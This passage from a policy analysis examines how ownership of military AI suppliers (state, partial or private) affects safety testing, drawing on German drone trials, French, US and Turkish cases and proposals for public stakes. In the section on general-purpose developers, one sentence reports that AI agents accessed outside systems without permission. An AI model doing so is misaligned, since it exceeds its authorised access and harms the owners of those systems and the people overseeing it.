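The agency's shareholdings also raise a question about the independence of testing. It owns 15% of TRtest, a testing and certification company. If TRtest tested an STM drone for the Turkish forces, the agency would be the buyer and a part-owner of both the drone's maker and its tester. The agency has no recorded stake in Baykar, so it would have one fewer conflict of interest if TRtest tested a Baykar drone. Tests of either firm's drones could remain secret. Transparency International's *Turkey*, part of a separate index of governments, describes the defence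 sector as "extremely opaque" and external oversight of it as restricted.

### The German attack drones

In Germany, the public learned from the press about failed trials of loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive into a target. Parliament then put limits on the contracts. The drones came from two private start-ups, Helsing and Stark, and an established private arms company, Rheinmetall.

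#### How the failures became known

In October 2025 Stark took its Virtus drone to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya where the military tries out equipment before buying it. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* reports that Stark, founded the year before, brought four drones and launched two. Both missed, by a considerable distance according to one witness, and the battery of one apparently caught fire. The Jerusalem Post reports that Virtus had also failed twice days earlier in a trial by the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr.

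The German trial was secret, but the Financial Times broke the news of the four misses, and other newspapers added details from unnamed sources. Insiders told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that Stark had left the range in Kenya early because the tests were going badly, The Jerusalem Post reported. Reports of the trial also said that the HX-2, made by Stark's rival Helsing, scored 17 hits in 17 launches, according to UNITED24 Media.

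These leaks gave the public test results, which the Turkish audit and the transparency index did not. But readers could not check the figures or tell whether the sources had an interest in the outcome. A source quoted in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* denied that the leak came from the company. That leaves soldiers, officials and competitors as possible sources, and a competitor would have had an obvious reason to leak the results.

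Stark replied that it makes progress by "testing often, learning quickly and always pushing boundaries". This is a reasonable defence of a failed developmental test, but it would be much weaker if the army had been about to rely on the drone.

The reported samples are small but still informative, if the figures are right. A drone that normally hits 90% of the time would miss every time in only one of 10,000 sets of four attempts, and one that hits half the time would do so in about 6% of sets. Virtus's hit rate was therefore very unlikely to have been close to 90% under those conditions. Helsing's result was impressive but less conclusive than it looks, because a drone with a true hit rate of 84% would still have about a 5% chance of hitting 17 times out of 17.

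The failures did not immediately change the government's plans. A few days after the Kenyan exercise, Germany was preparing to give Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall about €300 million each for up to 12,000 drones, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). The drones were for a new German brigade in Lithuania.

By December the Bundeswehr had held more trials, at its Altmark training centre. This time it released a video and a statement that every participating manufacturer had scored direct hits. DroneXL (2026) reports that General Carsten Breuer, the head of the armed forces, spoke of hit probabilities above 90% and considered this good enough to start buying.

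Virtus may well have improved in the meantime. How much Breuer's figure proves depends on the number of launches and the conditions. A drone that hit 19 times in 20 could easily have a true rate of about 80%, while 190 hits in 200 would make a true rate below 90% very unlikely. The video showed attacks on a truck-sized target at a training centre, and that target may be much easier to find than a truck under trees in falling snow.

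The two sets of trials also suggest that the public sees a biased selection of results. The bad results came out through leaks and the good ones through an official statement. A ministry that publishes only the tests its favoured products pass can mislead people without making a false claim, whether the supplier is private or state-owned.

#### What parliament required

The budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted on the drones on 25 February 2026. It approved first orders from Helsing and Stark worth €540 million in total, as the German news agency dpa reported. It also attached several conditions:

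| Condition | What it controls |
|---|---|
| A limit of €1 billion for each company, with another vote before the ministry can order more | Money |
| Reports from the defence ministry on further spending under the seven-year agreements | Mainly money |
| Drones must meet qualification standards and military requirements before the ministry can spend the full sum | Testing |

Militarnyi's *Bundestag Cuts Funding for Kamikaze Drones for German Army* puts the ministry's planned spending at about €4.4 billion, so the committee's first condition cut the amount by more than half. But the ministry could still buy almost four times as much as it first ordered without another vote. Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) gives the limit as €1 billion for each contract, while DroneXL (2026) describes a combined limit of €2 billion.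 The difference would matter if the ministry wanted to buy much more from one company than the other.

The third reported condition, that a company must pass certain tests before it can receive most of the money, is the most relevant to safety evaluation, but the evidence for it is weak. The source is osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering “Kamikaze” Drones*, whose figures for the contracts conflict with the other reports. If the condition exists as described, its value depends on who sets the standards and whether the committee can see the results or has to accept the ministry's word.

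The committee used a binding resolution, which Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* calls "control-by-instalment". This suits AI because a supplier may retrain its model many times in seven years. A committee that approved the whole purchase at once would have little leverage if a later version were worse. Here, the committee can demand new test results before a second vote. However, the agreed limits depend on how much the ministry spends, not on how much the software changes.

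Besides the committee's concern about test results, the Green party objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. Outsiders could question a private owner's influence because they knew who owned part of the company. STM's critics would have found it harder to raise an equivalent question.

A focus on test results can also draw attention away from other questions. Before the vote, the German anti-militarist group IMI complained that the public was debating whether the drones worked but hardly discussing whether to buy attack drones at all. If the drones had hit all their targets in October, the press might have paid even less attention to the decision.

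Tassev wrote in the newspaper junge Welt that the ministry later asked the committee to approve a loitering munition from Rheinmetall as well. The request gave the committee another chance to compare products and set conditions.

The German case supports only part of the argument for private ownership. Because the companies were competing for the same contracts, several people had a reason to talk about the results. A state-owned monopoly would have no competitor at the test range to do so, though soldiers could still leak the results. Parliament's power came from its control of the budget, so it could have set the same limits on purchases from a state-owned firm.

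### What general-purpose AI developers publish

Companies that develop general-purpose models and also sell to armed forces publish system cards, which are reports on a model's tests. In 2026, some of them also disclosed that their agents had accessed outside systems without permission. Both the cards and the disclosures describe how a product behaves, so they come closer to safety evaluation than a company's financial accounts do.

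System cards have two main limitations as sources on military AI. The developer chooses which tests to run and how to describe them, and it may know little about how the military's version performs. For example, Anthropic could not have included the results of the Pentagon's tests of Claude unless the Pentagon had shared them. A member of Congress could read a system card's account of a model's general abilities and dangers and still not know how often the model makes mistakes in intelligence analysis.

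A company's disclosures of its own failures are more credible than its praise of its products, because it has less to gain from inventing failures. However, outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents the company missed or did not disclose. An incident that affects another organisation's computers is also harder to hide than one inside a classified military network, so public disclosures may poorly represent failures in military use.

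The American government's own reviews of new models could provide a second opinion. But Fortune (2026) reported that the voluntary framework Trump ordered in June was confidential. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition's letter, dated 9 September, urging Trump to release it. There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as instructions for a cyberattack, but there is less reason to keep the public from knowing what kinds of test the government runs and what happens when a model fails one.

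#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

An outside auditor could give private developers some of the scrutiny that state audit is supposed to give public bodies. But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, so a regulator could not fine a company under it for dismissing its auditor or ignoring the findings, and a court could not order the company to comply. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The person overseeing the accord could publicly criticise a company but would need a separate legal power to punish it.

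Companies might still keep their promises, because breaking one could embarrass them and make Congress more likely to pass a law. These pressures work only if someone outside the company finds out, so it matters a great deal whether the auditor can publish its findings. An auditor that the company selects and pays also has a reason to avoid offending it. An audit of internal controls might show that a developer followed its testing procedures, but not whether the tests were any good.

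The Pentagon could make similar duties enforceable by writing them into its contracts, along with a right to see the auditor's report and to end the contract if the company refuses. Congress could require audits by law and have the reports sent to its defence committees. A government that owned an AI developer could appoint an auditor without either step, but it could also withhold the report from everyone outside the government.

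## In-house agencies and partial state ownership

A government can get some of an owner's powers without owning a whole company. It can build AI with its own staff, or buy a minority of a supplier's shares. Either arrangement helps safety evaluation only if it gives the state something that a good contract would not, such as a seat on the board, a veto, fuller information or the right to stop work. The main arrangements usually bring these powers:

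| Arrangement | Seats, votes and vetoes | Information about tests | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house platform | None needed | Whatever the ministry's own staff have | The ministry can order it |
| Company's model on the ministry's computers | None | What the contract grants, plus the ministry's own tests | The ministry can stop using the model, but the company can go on developing it |
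| Minority stake with special rights, as in Safran | Some | Mainly what reaches the board | Only on matters the rights cover |
| Minority stake without votes | None | What the contract grants | What the contract grants |

The first two rows can describe the same system, because a ministry may build its own platform around a model that a company trained.

### France's defence AI agency

France combines in-house work, private supply and partial state ownership. According to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*, the defence ministry's AI projects used to follow the interests of the separate services. To coordinate the projects, the ministry set up an agency called AMIAD, which began work in summer 2024.

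AMIAD manages the agreement that the ministry signed in December 2025 with Mistral AI, a private French developer. The agreement lets all the armed forces, and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models. Mistral will adapt the models to defence data and run them on French infrastructure, which it says ensures "full control over critical data and technologies" (CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*).

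A ministry that runs a model on its own computers can keep the usage logs and prevent the supplier from changing the model without notice. But running the model does not reveal what pictures or text the supplier used to train the original model, and the ministry cannot make the supplier's engineers fix a fault unless the contract requires it.

The ministry has also built its own platform, GenIAl, which offers a chatbot, translation and summaries. It opened in December 2024 and had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025. LeMagIT reports that the ministry used in-house experts to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors. GenIAl uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters. The ministry's testers can therefore examine those parameters without owning the developer or negotiating with it, though developers of such models often do not publish their training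 data.

The number of users suggests that staff find GenIAl useful, but it does not measure accuracy. Similarly, 80% of the 10,000 civil servants who tried a separate French government chatbot wanted more tools of this kind, according to Alliancy's *Avec « Notre IA », l’État accélère sa mue souveraine dans l’intelligence artificielle*. The government now plans to extend GenIAl to other ministries, including interior and justice, mainly to depend less on foreign technology. Days before the announcement, the American government had restricted access to two Anthropic models, which showed that a foreign supplier's government can also cut off a customer.

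France has stricter rules for AI in weapons. On 19 June 2026, the defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared military AI an "essential security interest". Erkul Dayanç (2026), in *France designates military AI as 'essential security interest'*, reports that the policy covers AI in systems that can use or suppress force, and subjects them to state oversight from the design of the algorithm to its use in the field. This is more oversight than a purchase contract usually provides, and it applies whoever owns the developer.

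The policy also allows exceptional purchasing procedures, which Vautrin said could cut timelines from months to weeks. A few weeks might be enough to sign a contract but not to photograph tanks in every season. If the procedures shorten only the paperwork, they need not reduce testing, and the promised oversight could reveal some faults later. The ministry left the details to new mechanisms that AMIAD was to introduce in the following months.

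AMIAD has a conflict of interest. It coordinates AI projects, manages the contract with Mistral and supplies its own technology, and it will also oversee military AI policy. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has a similar mix of duties. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotics unit called Pendragon among the uses of the Mistral partnership. An agency that wants Pendragon to succeed is not the ideal judge of whether the unit's robots are safe. France's arms procurement agency, the DGA, could provide a second opinion, although both agencies belong to the same ministry.

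#### Contracts at a part-owner

The DGA is reviewing its contract clauses to make military systems more open to AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). With an open architecture, the ministry could replace a drone's recognition model without replacing the drone. Testers could also run two companies' models on the same drone and compare them. But each new combination would need its own tests, since two products that work separately can fail together, as the US Navy found with its drone boats.

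The DGA is using contracts to do this even though the French state owns shares in several large suppliers, including more than a quarter of Thales. One reason may be that a contract clause can bind every supplier, including those with no state shareholder. Another may be that European governments with a lot of influence over arms companies tend to promise to use it with restraint.

A board seat is also a poor way to get testers the information they need. A state-appointed director will probably hear about a failed test that threatens a major contract, but not about a training set with too few snowy pictures. Company law generally requires directors to act in the company's interest and keep its secrets, so they may not be free to tell the ministry's testers what they learn. France's shareholdings may help it keep companies French and influence their strategy, but they add little to what a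 tester can get from a well-written contract.

### The US Air Force's chatbot

The US Air Force launched a chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024 so that staff could try generative AI on an unclassified military network. The Air Force Research Laboratory's launch statement, *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, called it an "experimental bridge" while the Air Force explored maturing commercial products. The Air Force therefore expected from the start that commercial tools might replace it.

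NIPRGPT was only partly in-house. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it, but an Air Force spokesperson described it as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated in coordination with the laboratory (DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*). More than 700,000 people across the Pentagon used it during its pilot phase.

The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026, but after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, it moved the closure to 31 December, when the current contract ended. ExecutiveGov reports that GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini, later added xAI's models, and is open to all three million military, civilian and contract staff. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said the switch would simplify the service's capabilities, and nobody involved suggested that NIPRGPT was unsafe.

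#### What the Air Force disclosed about its tests

The Air Force has published a little about how it evaluated NIPRGPT. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes how the department evaluated language models before adding them, citing purchasing rules, security requirements, the software's origin and "extensive tests" by a certified red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The Air Force also reported independent cybersecurity assessments but withheld the accreditation details from the public.

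People outside the development team examined the system's security, but these checks do not show how often it gave wrong answers. The Air Force warned users that the models could invent facts and made users responsible for checking the output. The document does not discuss accuracy, but because it is about cybersecurity, this is only weak evidence that nobody measured it. Still, the public could not have learned NIPRGPT's error rate from the document, so in-house development did not bring much openness in this case.

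Running its own platform did give the Air Force useful information. The Air Force logged and audited all interactions, and its spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*) that data on real use had informed the whole department's AI strategy and its view of the risks. A customer can get the same information under a contract that gives it the logs. Anthropic, for example, could not see the prompts that the military gave Claude.

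The closure may have wasted some of this evidence. Users had three weeks to move, and the Air Force gave them no tool for exporting their work and warned that their chat histories would no longer be available. A tester could have put 1,000 real questions from staff to Gemini and had experts compare its answers with NIPRGPT's. This is still possible if the Air Force kept copies of the chats, and it told DefenseScoop that it was finalising a plan for the data.

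NIPRGPT also shows how easily a military can stop an in-house system. The Air Force needed only a memo and the end of a contract, but when the Pentagon tried to stop using Claude, two lawsuits followed, mainly because it also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The loss of expertise is a less visible drawback of closing such a platform. Engineers who have connected several models to a military network will know what to ask the next vendor, and the Pentagon's 2022 review found that the department lacked people who could assess vendors' answers. If the laboratory's staff now help test the models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon has kept much of the benefit of in-house development while buying better models.

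### Government stakes without board seats

The American government has been buying shares in companies on a large scale. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the practice, counts 41 companies in which the current administration has acquired or sought a stake. Fifteen of the deals have closed, four have partly closed and 22 have only been announced. The best-known deal is for a 10% stake in Intel.

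A shareholder with a tenth of the votes usually cannot elect a director without support from other shareholders. Any board seat, veto or special access to information would have to come from the agreement to buy the shares. If the agreement omits them, the government has the same oversight of Intel's chips as any other large customer.

Most of these stakes are in suppliers of minerals and other materials, but some are in technology companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to grant about $2 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computers, in return for shares.

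#### What section 1051 would allow

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to give the Pentagon a permanent legal basis for such investments. Section 1051 of its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital buy shares until the end of 2037. The office now mainly makes and guarantees loans. The bill would authorise $250 million for the first year, though appropriators would still have to approve the money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026).

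DeHaven (2026), in *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio*, lists the main limits on the office's investments. The office could invest only in critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. It could put no more than $500 million into one company, and the Pentagon could not hold more than half of any company. The office could not take board seats or other voting representation.

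The last limit matters most for oversight. It would protect companies from political interference, but it would also remove the powers that normally distinguish an owner from a customer. The bill, in the text on Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), does require information, though mostly about money and people:

| Who receives it | What they would learn |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon, before it invests | Foreign influence over the company, every owner of 5% or more, and conflicts of interest between its leaders and federal officials |
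| Congress's defence committees, after the Pentagon signs a term sheet | The unredacted terms, the legal basis, the estimated cost and the conditions for selling the shares |
| The same committees, before a binding agreement | A briefing, followed by a wait of 15 business days, or 30 if the investment is $50 million or more |

A committee could use the waiting period to object to a deal. Nothing in these provisions would give it the company's test results.

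Section 1051 would not let the Pentagon buy equity in an AI developer, because AI is not among the four permitted fields. A related section would make the Office of Strategic Capital's authority the only authority for equity investments under the main body of defence law. If Congress passed both sections as written, the government would have to use another law or another agency, such as the Commerce Department, to take a stake in an AI company.

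The bill's fate is uncertain. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July the full Senate's 50–46 vote on bringing it to the floor fell short of the number needed to overcome a filibuster. The House passed its own defence bill eight days later. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November, and Congress had not finished the bill at the start of December. If Congress does not finish it by 3 January 2027, both versions will lapse and the new Democratic majorities will start again. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said that he wants to examine contracts and other financial support for private companies.

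#### When the buyer owns one of the bidders

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, has asked who would get a contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. Suppose the government owns 40% of company A. A bids $100 million for a contract that would earn it a $15 million profit, and company B bids $96 million. The government's share of A's profit would be $6 million, so A's bid would cost the government a net $94 million. The government would save money by choosing the higher bid, and B would have good reason to consider that unfair.

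The same conflict can affect testing. If disclosing a serious fault reduced A's value by $1 billion, the government would lose $400 million on its shares. Government testers who reported the fault would therefore be harming their employer's investment.

The bill would weaken this financial motive, because the proceeds from selling shares would go to the Treasury and the Pentagon could not spend them. Officials would still have reputations to protect. Before investing, the office's director would have to certify to Congress that the stake was the most cost-effective and practical option, and that certification would look foolish if the product then failed its tests. A programme office that has spent years on a weapon faces similar pressure, so a stake would mostly add to an existing bias.

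Officials or their associates may also have a personal interest. Donald Trump Jr.'s venture firm had invested in Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker that later received a proposed Pentagon loan of $620 million. The Senate committee reportedly voted down a ban on government stakes in companies with ties to the president, his family or his cabinet (Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026)). Senator Elizabeth Warren has drafted an amendment that would similarly ban stakes in companies in which senior officials hold significant interests.

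Supporters of the bill point out that the administration is buying stakes anyway, under a patchwork of laws. A committee staff member told Washington Technology that the bill had "a very robust reporting regime and ethics regime" (*NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, 2026). Under the bill, Congress would learn more than it knows now, including the terms of past deals. But the committee acknowledged in its own report that such tools carry a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption".

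A government stake without voting rights seems a poor choice for safety evaluation, because it gives the government an interest in the company's success but no new right to inspect its products. To support a supplier without this conflict of interest, the government can use grants, loans or long-term contracts, as DeHaven and Holtz-Eakin suggest. It can attach testing conditions to all of them.

### Sharing the profits of AI companies

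In June 2026, President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering government stakes in leading AI developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan under which OpenAI would donate shares to the government to finance a fund. Americans could share in the industry's profits through the fund, perhaps as a dividend to households. OpenAI had proposed something similar in an April policy paper, and White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with its chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year.

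The argument for such a fund is that AI companies may become extremely profitable, and a public stake would spread the gains to many people who own no shares in them. This argument does not depend on whether the companies test their models well. The government could also share the profits through taxes, without owning any part of the companies.

A profit-sharing fund could make safety slightly harder to enforce. Suppose it owns 10% of a developer, and the government orders a delay for more testing that costs the company $10 billion in profit. The fund loses $1 billion, or less than $8 for each of about 130 million American households. Few voters would object to a safety test over $8, but the officials who run the fund would notice the full $1 billion, and a developer that had donated its shares might expect some sympathy in return. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping the fund's managers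 out of any decision about testing.

### The safety case for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders went further in June, calling for the government to own half of each big AI developer, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as Deutscher reports. Trump replied that the two men were not that far apart on the economics. If the shares carried votes, a stake of exactly half would let the government block any decision that needed a shareholder vote, but not pass one alone. The companies would therefore fall just short of being state-owned firms in the sense used here.

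A safety argument for public ownership needs different premises from the argument about profits:

1. Competition leads private developers to release models before they have tested them enough.
2. An owner could order more tests, a delay or a halt.
3. The government would use this power to make the models safer.
4. Laws and contracts could not achieve the same result more easily.

The first premise is plausible. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development and more government oversight. The second premise is true of a majority owner and partly true of a government with half the votes. It is false for the stakes in section 1051, and it would also be false for a fund that only collected dividends.

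The third premise is the weakest at the moment. Trump has rejected calls for a broad slowdown and described some warnings about AI as a "hoax". If his government had owned half of Anthropic in September 2026, it could have used its votes against the slower pace that the company's chief executive wanted. A later president might do the opposite. Public ownership therefore makes safety depend heavily on who wins elections.

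The fourth premise is also doubtful. The bill requiring developers to submit their most powerful models for government review before release would give the government much of the same power without buying any shares. Congress has not passed that bill, but taking half of several very large companies would also need Congress's support and would probably be much harder to get through.

#### The Pentagon's objection

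Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, opposes both nationalisation and partial ownership. When CNBC asked him on 16 September whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, he answered "I hope not" and said he did not want the government "to get in the middle", BOL News reports. He noted that the leading American developers had become some of the world's largest businesses. He would rather let companies develop products and have the government enforce existing laws when something goes wrong.

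Commercial success is a reason not to disrupt these companies, but it doesn't show that they test their models well enough for war. Punishment after a failure is also a weak incentive in military AI, because the victims may be foreign civilians who cannot bring a case and the evidence may be classified. Michael's approach would work better if the Pentagon tested products thoroughly before using them, which it can do as a customer.

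Michael's own record suggests that the government can pressure a developer without owning shares in it. Six months earlier, he had written the memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. But the Pentagon was trying to control how it could use Claude, not how carefully Anthropic built it.

### One national project or several developers

Some forms of nationalisation would also merge the developers into a single state-led project, which is a separate choice from ownership. Under Sanders's proposal, for example, the government could own half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic and let them go on competing.

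Security is one argument for merging companies into a single project. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance per year of losing its best model to foreign spies. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project with the same defences would have a 10% chance, but it would be a more attractive target, and one theft would expose the country's best work. If its risk rose to 30%, most of the advantage would disappear. The government could also protect separate companies by setting security standards for all of them.

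A single project might also be less hurried, because no domestic rival could release a model first. But it would still compete with China, and officials who believed they were racing for national survival might skip more tests than a company that feared losing customers.

The main argument against merging the developers is that it would concentrate power. The same government would build the most capable AI, use it in war, decide whether it was safe and control what the public learned. Several useful checks require more than one developer. A ministry can reject a bad model if it can buy another, and testers can compare one company's results with a rival's. An engineer who objects to a dangerous decision can resign and find similar work elsewhere.

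Private ownership does not guarantee these checks. Michael has also warned against giving too much power to a small group of AI executives, and a private monopoly would remove most of the same alternatives. But a private monopoly could still sue the government, so courts could restrain the government's dealings with it. Anthropic won its case in California as an independent company with its own lawyers and a reason to sue. The director of a national AI project who received the same demands would probably have to comply or resign.
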